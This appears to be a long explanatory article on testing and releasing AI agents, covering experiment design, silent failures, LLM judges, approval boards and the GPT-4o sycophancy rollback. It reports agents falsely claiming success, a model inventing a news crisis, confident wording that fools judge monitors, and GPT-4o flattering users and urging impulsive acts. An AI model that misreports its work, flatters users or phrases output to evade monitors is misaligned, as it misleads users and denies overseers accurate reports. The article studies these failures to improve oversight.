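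In the preprint *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) estimated that interference accounted for 32.6% of the drop in bookings in the home-by-home test. They call this a lower bound because cluster assignment reduces interference but doesn't remove it. In a second experiment, on suggested prices, they estimated the share at 54%, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance. Earlier studies, partly based on simulations, found that simple marketplace tests could overstate effects by up to 100%.

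### Bigger groups and alternating versions

An operator can limit interference by giving the same version to everyone who shares a resource. The shop could randomise by support team if each team has its own queue. A company testing a coding agent could randomise by repository, because people working on the same code affect each other's results. A business with separate staff in each country could randomise by country.

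The cost is a less precise comparison. Complaints handled by one team tend to turn out alike because the team shares a manager and habits. If n complaints come from teams that handle m each, and the correlation between outcomes within a team is ρ, the test is worth only about this many independent complaints:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 10,000 complaints come from 40 teams, 250 per team, and complaints from the same team have a correlation of only 0.05, they carry about as much information as 740 independent complaints. More complaints from the same 40 teams would add very little, so the shop needs more teams.

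The other approach is a switchback experiment, in which the operator switches everybody between versions together. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a new fare system by treating a whole city as one unit. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023) explains that having only one version active at a time helps to account for interference through queues. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) recommends switchbacks for tests of internet traffic, where connections using different versions at the same time would compete for the same capacity.

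If the shop chooses a version at random for every four-hour period, two weeks give it only 84 periods to compare, even though it handles 140,000 complaints in that time. A queue that builds up under one version carries over into the next period. Discarding the first hour after each possible switch would reduce this effect but lose a quarter of the data. Longer periods would also reduce it, but whole days would leave only 14 periods. Strict alternation would distort the comparison if it always gave one version the busy mornings.

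An agent's memory can also carry over between versions, so each version needs its own memory. Switchbacks can't measure long-term trust, because the same people keep moving between versions.

### What to randomise for an agent

An agent's work gives operators several possible units for random assignment:

| Unit | What the test can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The effect of one reply at a certain point | Can't show how a version handles a whole task |
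| Task | The result of one piece of work | Users carry expectations from one version to the other |
| User | Trust, habits and repeat use | Users may share queues, stock or colleagues |
| Organisation | Effects on shared work | Usually too few organisations for a precise result |

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) proposes randomising individual turns to measure the effect of, say, an uncivil message. The result applies only to the points in a conversation where researchers intervened. For an agent that takes actions, changing versions between messages would also mean that one version takes over the other's unfinished work.

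*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes live tests that assigned each conversation a version of a software agent. A user kept the same version throughout a conversation but could get another in the next. Each comparison ran for two or three weeks and collected at least 150 ratings per version. Changing the model affected ratings more than changing the software around it. This design works well for judging separate tasks, but a user who has just seen one version do a task badly may check the agent's work more closely in the next conversation, whichever version they get.

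Several recent tests randomised users instead. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a month-long test in which a language model reordered the homes that a property assistant suggested. Users who got the reordered results scheduled 4.8% more visits. Scheduled visits are a more useful measure than clicks, but a month is too short to show whether the gain lasts. Buyers also compete for the same homes, so some of the extra visits could have displaced visits by the other group.

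*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) calculates almost all its results per user, so a few heavy users don't dominate them. The project replaced three models with one over several phases, and the paper sensibly avoids comparing the final version directly with the original. If one version gains 3% in spring and its successor gains another 3% in autumn, the team can't assume a total gain of 6%, because the users, the tasks and the surrounding software may have changed in between. To measure the total gain, the team would need a new test against the original, or a holdback group that had kept the original.

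Randomising users isn't always acceptable. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) notes that showing customers different prices could count as price discrimination. Refunds raise a similar problem if one customer with a broken lamp gets £30 and another gets nothing. The shop could assign versions by product, so that everyone with the same lamp gets the same treatment, but randomising items usually gives a test less statistical power than randomising users.

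The shop may need more than one test of the same release. It could randomise customers to compare how often each version makes a wrong refund decision, since that depends little on the queue, and then run a switchback to measure waiting times.

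## Which measurements catch an agent that fails without an error message?

A fair comparison between two versions still misses any failure that nobody measures, and an agent can fail while every service metric looks healthy. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four nearly identical requests to a commercial search service that agents can use as a tool. A search for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 results when it used the service's own terms, "vp" and "51,200". It returned none when "vice_president" replaced "vp". When "51-200" replaced "51,200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size limit, because the service ignored a limit it couldn't parse. All four responses carried HTTP 200, the code for a successful request.

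An agent that searches for people and gets zero results will probably tell its user that none exist. Monitoring tools usually judge a request's success by its HTTP code, so a well-formed response containing an invented answer passes, as *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with a database query that runs without error but includes trial accounts the agent says it excluded.

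Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system over eight weeks. The system had 4,286 automated tests, which kept passing during most of the failures. In one case, a bug saved an error page where the system expected news. The language model turned the page into an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and sent it out as a routine digest. People caught about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output. Wu runs the system and counted only silent failures, so the figures don't show how many faults the tests caught.

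### Fast signals and slow ones

An operator can look for silent failures at several points, but the earliest signals are usually the furthest from the harm itself. For the hypothetical shop's complaints agent, they might be:

| Signal | Typical delay | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call patterns | Seconds | The agent announces a refund without calling the refund tool | Unusual steps may be correct |
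| Escalations | Minutes | The agent passes more cases to staff | Passing a case on may be the right decision |
| Corrections and reversals | Hours to days | Staff cancel a refund, or a customer complains again | People correct only the mistakes they notice |
| Audited samples | Days | Staff read 100 random conversations | Reviewers miss mistakes too |
| Final outcomes | Weeks | Customers dispute payments or leave | Many other things affect them |

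Tool calls can expose an agent that claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. In simulated airline and retail support, it made up a little under half of all failed tasks. The share was only 3% in a telecom test where the simulated customer could check the result, but that was the only test of its kind. In a typical false success on a separate set of tasks with personal apps, the agent read data many times, changed nothing and then reported that it was done.

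A simple program trained on the wording of the support conversations caught 72% of false successes when allowed to flag 10% of cases, compared with 13% for the best language model given the same job. Half of the program's flags were false alarms. Advani also took closing messages in which agents had admitted failure and rewrote them to sound confident. This changed the verdicts of both the program and the language models in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. Training an agent to avoid such flags may only teach it to phrase things differently. It is safer for the shop to compare every refund the agent announces with the payment company's records. That catches a missing refund however confident the message sounds, but doesn't show whether the customer deserved one.

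Escalation rates are harder to interpret. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, uses customer satisfaction as its main live measure and the escalation rate only as a secondary one, because handing a case to a person is sometimes the correct outcome. A falling rate could mean that the agent solves more cases, or that customers can't find how to reach a person.

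A customer's silence is just as ambiguous. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, distinguishes in *Autonomous Resolution* between a "hard" resolution, which the customer confirms, and a "soft" one, in which the customer leaves without asking for more help. The company explains in the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that it bills for a resolution when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help, so someone who gives up in frustration can count as resolved. If the shop's agent "resolves" 700 of 1,000 complaints but 600 of those customers left without confirming, the true number could be anywhere from 100 to 700.

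One remedy is to count how many customers come back. A user asked Intercom for this in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), noting that even customers who confirm a solution may later find that it didn't work. Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but the forum thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) raises the case of a customer who gets in touch some other way. To include these customers, the shop should match repeat complaints by order number across chat, email and phone. The count will still miss customers who got a refund they didn't deserve, since they have no reason to complain.

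Audits can catch those cases if staff choose the conversations at random rather than reading only the ones with complaints. Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently review the same 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, including 8 that both identified. Having two people read part of each sample would give the shop some idea of how much a single reader misses.

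### When a language model does the scoring

Staff can't read 10,000 complaints a day, so operators often use a second language model, known as a judge, to grade the agent's work. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good conversations that it passes. If the true failure rate is f, then

flagged share = sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)

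The first term is the failures the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for f gives

f = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Suppose the shop's judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and flags 8% of complaints. The estimated failure rate is

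(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%.

Out of 10,000 complaints, the agent mishandles 400, and the judge flags 320 of them. The judge also flags 480 of the 9,600 that the agent handled well. It therefore flags 8% of all complaints, twice the true failure rate of 4%, and three in five flags are wrong.

The shop has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by having staff label some complaints, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the margin of error. If staff label 100 failures and 200 good conversations, the shop's 4% could be anywhere from about 0% to 8%. With 800 good conversations, the range narrows to about 2% to 6%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small batch first, then labelling more of whichever group adds more uncertainty. For the shop, that would mean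 labelling more good conversations, because a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot when failures are rare.

The shop could also use those 900 labels to estimate the failure rate without a judge. If staff read 900 complaints chosen at random and found that the agent had failed on 4% of them, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2 points using the judge. The judge is still useful for choosing which conversations staff should read, and the shop can reuse its calibration every day, but only while the judge keeps making the same kinds of mistake.

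A new version of the agent can change those mistakes. Suppose the old version fails 4% of complaints and the new one 6%, but the new one sounds so confident that the judge catches only 40% of its failures. The judge then flags

0.40 × 6% + 0.05 × 94% = 7.1%

of the new version's complaints. If the shop applies the old calibration, it gets a failure rate of 2.8% and concludes that the new version is better, when it actually fails half as often again.

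Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two models answered biology exam questions, and a judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. With a shared calibration, the estimate ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. The arithmetic is the same for agent tasks as for exam questions, so the shop should label complaints from both the canary and the control.

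No correction can help if the judge's findings don't affect the release decision. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic gate that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged none, while human review found 23 defects. With zero flags, the formula gives a failure rate of zero, or a negative rate if the assumed specificity is below 100%. But the judge had detected many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, but it had no category for such faults and labelled 113 of them as "brand voice" problems. The gate didn't use the judge's scores anyway and responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. These were generated conversations with one company's agent, weighted towards difficult cases, so the miss rate may be lower in ordinary use.

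Monitors can also fail silently. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months. In the follow-up paper, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, the program built to catch plausible but false output had ten silent failures during development and twice attributed a fault to a working component. As with canary analysis, the shop can test its monitoring with a planted fault, such as a refund that the agent announces but never pays, and confirm that the alarm reaches a person.

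### Nubank's support agents

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the digital bank Nubank that answers customers asking where their bank card is. Nubank launched each variant at 1% of traffic and then expanded it, watching satisfaction, self-service, escalations and errors.

The first version could only search help articles and transfer customers to staff. Nubank then added a step-by-step routine based on its staff procedures, tools to look up deliveries and customer data, and a way to detect frustrated customers and transfer them early. Later versions could order a replacement card, and had rules about which tool to use and how long replies should be. These changes improved the agent's answers and also expanded its permissions.

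Before each live test, language-model judges scored the candidate on real or simulated conversations. Three analysts had labelled examples for each judge, and software used their labels and explanations to rewrite its instructions. One set of instructions grew from about 12 lines to 80. The original had penalised the agent for not asking for an address even when the customer didn't need a new card. Tuning improved all four judges for which the paper reports accuracy:

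| What the judge checks | Always choosing the commoner answer | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to replace a card | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Collecting the customer's address | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Use of delivery data | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Short replies | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The 89% is uncertain because the test set was small. Nubank had 90 labelled examples for that judge and kept 30% for the final test, so the judge apparently got 24 of 27 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 72% to 96%. The judge of delivery data still gets more than a quarter of cases wrong. The study compares versions by the failure rates measured with these judges and doesn't describe correcting those rates for the judges' errors.

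In live A/B tests, Nubank's agent raised satisfaction by 37 points and the self-service rate by 29 percentage points. Nubank measures satisfaction by asking customers after a conversation whether they would recommend the service, then subtracting the percentage of critics from the percentage of enthusiasts. The self-service rate is the share of cases that customers complete without human help. The agent's final satisfaction score was 10 points below that of expert staff. The agent's first version couldn't look up a delivery or replace a card, so the gains include the effect of adding these abilities. Nubank's four other agents raised satisfaction by 4.5 to 40 points, while their self-service rates changed by −1.5 to +7.5 points, so a 29-point gain in self-service is unusual.

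Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the customer score and the self-service rate usually trade off. Suppose 80 of 100 customers have easy problems and give an average score of +50, and 20 have hard ones and give −50. The overall score is +30. If the agent transfers all the hard cases to staff, its score rises to +50 even though no conversation has improved, and self-service falls. An agent could also raise self-service at the expense of its score by making it hard to reach a person. Since both metrics rose a lot for card delivery, shifting cases to staff is unlikely to explain the result.

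The study's evidence that offline scores predict live results is weaker. Across 11 versions, lower failure rates went with higher satisfaction. Two of the best versions cut the average failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by about 37, while another barely changed either measure. The paper calls the correlation strong but gives no coefficient. Nubank also used the judges to reject weak candidates before the live tests, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked some of the rejected ones. Later versions also had more tools, which could have improved both measures even if the judges' scores are otherwise poor predictors. The people who built the system also wrote the study.

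A follow-up paper, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), reports a correlation of 0.74 between scores in simulated and real conversations, but for only four versions. With four points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The same judges scored both sets of conversations, so a mistake they made in both would make the simulation look more accurate than it was. Two of the 16 authors work for the company that makes the simulator.

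The live results are firmer. When Nubank replaced the model in its card-management agent, self-service rose by 8.8 percentage points and satisfaction stayed about the same, with a 95% interval from −4.0 to +1.6 points. That looks like an improvement, though a count of customers who came back would make it more convincing. In the simulation, the new model had failed one particular check in 35% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the old one, and Nubank reduced these failures by revising the prompt. The simulation couldn't test side effects because it used imitations of every tool that changes something.

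### Harm that appears later

A customer who rates the agent right after a conversation doesn't yet know whether the refund will arrive. The simplest fix is to lengthen the bake time. Wu's silent failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, so a wait of a few hours would have missed many of them, like Azure's 32-hour fault.

The shop can use its own records to decide how long to wait. Suppose that, of the customers whose refund never arrives, 20% complain again within three days, 60% within ten and 90% within thirty. With a three-day bake time, the shop would see only a fifth of these failures. If thirty days is too long to hold up a release, the shop could let the agent handle more customers after ten days and keep the refund limit low until it has the full month's results.

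It also has to compare complaints of the same age, because older complaints have had more time to lead to a second one. Suppose 1.5% of the complaints that the new version handled three days ago have led to a second one, compared with 1% of the old version's complaints after three days. The new version's rate is 50% higher, even though it is well below the 4% that last month's complaints have reached by now.

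Operators who can't wait for a later outcome use a proxy, an early measurement that stands in for it. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) argues that a team should measure how well the proxy predicts the outcome instead of assuming that it does. For each experiment, the team records the predicted and actual changes in the outcome, with the uncertainty of both. It fixes the prediction method before seeing the results so that it can't adjust the method to fit them.

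Even a well-tested proxy can stop working when the agent changes. If the new version tells customers that refunds take 14 days, fewer will complain within three days, even if just as many refunds go missing. User satisfaction can be similarly misleading. OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update looked good in live tests, but the company then withdrew it because it flattered users. A single quality score can also miss a change in something it doesn't measure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of an AI system's output fell by a factor of 6.5. In that study, no standard metric detected more than two of seven kinds of failure, so an operator needs several proxies that measure different things.

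### Stopping after one severe event

For the worst harms, waiting for a statistically clear difference between canary and control means letting more people get hurt. If the two groups are the same size and equally dangerous, each severe event is equally likely to happen in either. The chance that the first four all happen in the canary is over 6%, and the chance that the first five do is 1/32, or about 3%. A team that requires the usual 5% threshold would therefore let the new version harm five people before stopping the release.

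The shop should decide in advance which events will stop a release the first time they happen. Its list might include a refund above the limit, one customer seeing another's personal data, deleted records, and advice to keep using a lamp that gives electric shocks. Zhang and colleagues describe a case that would belong on a food company's list. A customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway, so the agent has to check what is already in the cart. The judge also classified problems like this as brand voice.

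There is still little general guidance on this. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend that release decisions consider catastrophic risk and broken constraints as well as task success, but they list monitoring for rare events as an open problem. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

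How often a rule raises false alarms determines whether it can run automatically. Payments are recorded, so software can stop the release as soon as one exceeds the limit. A judge that looks for dangerous advice is less certain. Even with 99.9% specificity, it would raise a false alarm about every two days on the canary's 500 daily complaints, and staff might start to ignore it. The shop could block further actions in the flagged conversation at the gateway while a member of staff reads it, and pause the whole canary if nobody has read it within 15 minutes.

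After a confirmed event, the shop should restart the release only when someone has found and fixed the cause. A short run without another event can't rule out harm this rare.

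## Are approval boards safer than automated gates?

When the measurements are inconclusive, somebody has to decide whether a release goes ahead. Many companies give this decision to a change approval board (or change advisory board), a group from outside the team that reviews a planned change and approves or rejects it before it reaches production. In peer review, another developer, usually on the same team, reads and approves the change. An automated gate is software that lets a change continue only if it meets preset conditions, such as a minimum canary score.

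### The case for each

A board sees several teams' plans at once, so it may notice that two of them want to change the payment system on the same weekend. Its members can ask questions that nobody has programmed, and they have less reason than the team to want the release. That independence can matter a lot, as it did when the Azure team asked to bypass Gandalf and then found that its own update was at fault.

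A peer reviewer knows the code better than a board does and usually reads it sooner, while mistakes are still easy to fix. Peer review can also satisfy segregation of duties, a common rule in regulated industries that someone other than the author must approve each change. However, a colleague may share the author's assumptions.

An automated gate applies the same checks to every change at any hour. A gate that uses a canary also has evidence from production, which doesn't exist yet when a board meets. But a gate can only catch what somebody thought to measure. Google's staged rollout, for example, never ran the code that caused its June 2025 outage. A board would probably have approved that code too, unless a member had asked how the rollout would test it.

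### DORA's survey

The best-known evidence against boards comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) sorted almost 1,000 respondents into four groups, based on their reports of how often their organisation deployed, how long a change took to reach production, how long it took to restore service after an incident, and what share of changes caused a problem that needed fixing. In the lowest group, which had 12% of respondents, changes typically took one to six months to reach production and 46% to 60% of them failed. In the other three groups, the typical failure rate was 0% to 15%.

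Respondents to DORA's survey were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a board or a senior manager. If half of all respondents worked under such a rule, about 17% of that half would be in the lowest group, compared with 7% of the rest. DORA also tested whether formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes and found no evidence that it was.

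The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because two of DORA's four measures concern speed. Waiting for a board takes time, so a board would push a team towards the lowest group even if it had no effect on failures.

The result on failures is more relevant but weak evidence. Respondents estimated their own failure rates, and DORA reports these in bands as wide as 0% to 15%. If respondents chose from the same bands, a board that cut failures from 3% to 1.5% wouldn't have changed anyone's answer. The survey therefore can't rule out that boards prevent some failures.

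DORA does have one result that suggests boards cause harm. It proposed that extra approvals slow teams down, so they release larger batches less often, and that these batches fail more. The data supported this, but part of the effect may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a team makes ten changes a week, and each has a 1.6% chance of being faulty. If the team releases them one at a time, 1.6% of its releases fail. If it has to wait for a weekly board and then releases all ten together, the chance that a release contains at least one fault is

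1 − 0.984¹⁰ ≈ 0.15, or 15%.

The number of faulty changes is the same with or without batching, but a team that counts each batch as one change will report a much higher failure rate. Batching is still worse, because a faulty batch is harder to diagnose and to roll back cleanly.

DORA recommends replacing outside approval with peer review, supported by automated tests and monitoring. Its current guidance suggests that boards still coordinate teams, help improve the release process and decide questions such as whether an early launch is worth the risk. It also advises teams to flag high-risk changes for extra scrutiny rather than treat all changes equally.

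### A million changes at British financial firms

According to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*, a 2021 review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, examined records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. The firms averaged 35,000 changes each. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6% of the changes caused an incident and that there were 13,767 incidents in all.

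Changes that the firms classed as major caused an incident 3.8% of the time. They caused about 2,600 incidents, which implies about 68,000 major changes, so about 8% of changes caused 19% of the incidents. HSF Kramer (2021) reports that participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them up. Emergency changes failed 1.5% of the time, slightly below average. The FCA thought firms might be more alert to the risks in an emergency, though emergency fixes may also be smaller.

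The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards had rejected none. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports the FCA's suggestion that boards may direct traffic, like flight control, more than they check quality. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, describes a tendency towards "rubber-stamping". It adds that most firms told the FCA they were confident in their own oversight, but that these answers were probably too favourable.

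The FCA's own announcement is more favourable to oversight. The regulator found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer also had higher success rates. These firms may simply be better run, but the review gives little support for abolishing oversight.

### What a 90% approval rate can mean

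A board that approves nearly everything may be useless, or it may be rejecting the right tenth. Suppose boards review 1,000 major changes and reject 100, and 3.8% of the 900 they approve cause an incident, which makes 34 incidents. How much the boards helped depends on how often the rejected changes would have failed:

| Failure rate of the rejected changes | Incidents prevented | Good changes blocked | Reduction in incidents |
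|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 4 | 96 | 10% |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 37% |
| 38% | 38 | 62 | 53% |

All three rows fit an approval rate of 90% and a failure rate of 3.8%. Records of completed changes can't show which row is right, because nobody made the rejected changes. Even a board that rejects nothing may prevent some incidents, if teams drop weak proposals before the meeting or prepare more carefully because they expect questions.

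Firms send their riskiest changes to boards, so the high failure rate of major changes isn't evidence against boards either. Suppose risky changes fail 8% of the time without a board and 4% with one, while routine changes fail 1% of the time. A firm that sends only the risky changes to its board will see reviewed changes fail four times as often as the rest, even though the board has halved their failure rate. DORA's survey has a similar problem, because an organisation may have set up its board after a run of bad releases.

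A firm could get a better answer by sending a random half of its major changes to the board and the other half to peer review. Using the same formula as for a canary, it would need about 1,200 changes in each group to detect a drop from 3.8% to 1.9%. The average firm in the FCA's sample made roughly 2,800 major changes a year, so the test would take about ten months. Regulated firms might need to exclude their most dangerous changes. A simpler check is to give the board a plan with a deliberate flaw and see whether anyone objects.

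### More code than people can review

A firm that makes 35,000 changes a year makes about 140 every working day. A board that spent ten minutes on each would need more than 23 hours a day. Reviewing only the 11 or so major changes each day would take nearly two hours, which is manageable, but AI coding tools are increasing the workload. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify adjusted its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity to handle the increase.

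DORA has found that greater use of AI goes with less stable software delivery. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) summarises its 2025 research, which included nearly 5,000 survey responses. RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's estimate that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses more AI will report being more effective but will also report more instability. Google Cloud (2025) attributes this to weak controls, arguing that a larger number of changes leads to instability when teams lack strong automated testing and fast feedback. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is again correlational and self-reported.

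The 2026 figures are harder to interpret. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about DORA's report on the returns from AI, says the failure rate in DORA's model rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. It also says monthly incidents are up nearly 60% and incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) are up 242%. If all three figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, which doesn't fit the faster output the post also reports.

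The 242% may not come from DORA's survey. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives almost the same figure, 242.7%, from the company's own data on 22,000 developers. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering work, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Both sources report an increase in incidents, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its size.

Faros AI also found that the median time a pull request spends in review had risen by 441%, and that 31% more pull requests were going through without review. Peer review, DORA's alternative to boards, is therefore under strain too. In the talk *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), Nathen Harvey of DORA encourages engineering leaders to move beyond bottlenecks such as code review. This would leave more to automated gates, making it more important that they measure the right things.

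### Who should approve a new agent version?

Automated gates are less reliable for AI agents than for most software, because more of an agent's failures go unmeasured. Human reviewers can catch some of these failures if they can stop a release that scores well. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, it had given good test results more weight than expert testers' doubts.

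But a board can't read 10,000 conversations a day either, and a polished summary of test scores gives it little to question. The board would do better to read a random sample of the agent's work and ask what the tests left out.

The hypothetical shop can sensibly divide changes by whether they expand the agent's permissions. A clearer explanation of the returns policy needs only peer review and a canary. Raising the refund limit from £50 to £2,000 needs more, because a clean canary at £50 can't show how fraudsters will behave when they can gain forty times as much. The shop also has to decide how much money it is willing to lose, which it can't settle by measurement. Someone outside the agent's team should approve the new limit, and the tool gateway should enforce the old one until it has a record of the approval.

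The automated gate should still be able to stop a release after the board has approved it. The board approves a release based on what people expect to happen, and the canary results may differ an hour later.

### Outside reviewers for AI companies

The shop's board works for the shop, so it has some interest in the release going ahead. AI companies have the same conflict, with much more money at stake. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after disappointing alignment tests, but that was its own choice. Outsiders are now starting to take part in such decisions.

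Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI). A Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says that each company has promised to set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are due to have minimum internal standards for controls that, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review the company's compliance by then.

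Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start a month before there are agreed standards to check against. The published deadlines give them no power to stop a release, and each company hires its own auditors. They could still find serious problems, but the FCA's boards show that reviewers may offer little challenge. It would help if the companies published how often the auditors objected and what changed as a result.

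In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would make outside review compulsory for the most capable AI models. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give embedded outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and that the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh compares the evaluators to the examiners bank supervisors place inside banks.

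The law would also require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment that may grow longer, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks.

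The wait is essentially a bake time, so it will reveal little if hardly anyone uses the model. AWS requires a minimum number of requests, and a law could similarly require a minimum amount of testing, some of which embedded evaluators could do.

DORA's finding about large batches suggests another risk. If every new model has to wait 60 to 90 days, a company may train fewer models, each a bigger advance on the last, with behaviour that is harder to predict. If the wait applies only to large advances, the company may instead take many steps small enough to avoid it. DORA studied ordinary software teams, so this is only an analogy, but drafters of such a law should consider both possibilities.

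David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the large companies it is supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big AI companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses that use many small custom models could not. A $1 million audit would take 0.01% of a company's annual revenue if it earns $10 billion, and 20% if it earns $5 million.

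Sacks is right about how fixed costs work, and Anthropic could probably afford the rules more easily than a new competitor could. But Amodei's proposal concerns frontier models, so whether it would burden the small custom models that worry Sacks depends on how the law defines "frontier". VandeHei and Allen also mention the long-standing concern that small models can be dangerous, particularly if people can download them and remove their safeguards. Defining "frontier" by what a model can do, rather than by its size or its maker's revenue, would spare most small models and still cover a dangerous one. However, someone would have to test the small models to identify the dangerous ones, and even a brief test costs money.

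## How have AI companies widened access to models and agents?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of several releases that went wrong. The companies chose what to include, but the accounts contain enough dates and admissions of mistakes to show where the staging failed. In some cases a faulty change reached very many users. In another, a model that only a few OpenAI staff had access to still affected people outside the company.

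### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

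The update generally scored well on OpenAI's offline tests, which don't involve live users, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem, and no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the experts' doubts because the test results were good.

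The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced it. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable while it switched versions. Neither step could help people who had already acted on the model's advice.

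OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge the update in the A/B test. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery will do well on such a test, so including more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI had tested its planned improvements separately, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial. The company's early view was that together they had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

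A slower rollout might still have helped. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of users for the weekend, roughly 25 million weekly users would have had the new version, and the other 95% would have kept the old model. Complaints from the 5% would probably have reached the company, since people could notice the flattery without special measurement.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. Volunteers may not represent other users, but they can explain what a thumbs-up doesn't convey. OpenAI also said it would announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected few people to notice.

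### Worse answers from the same models

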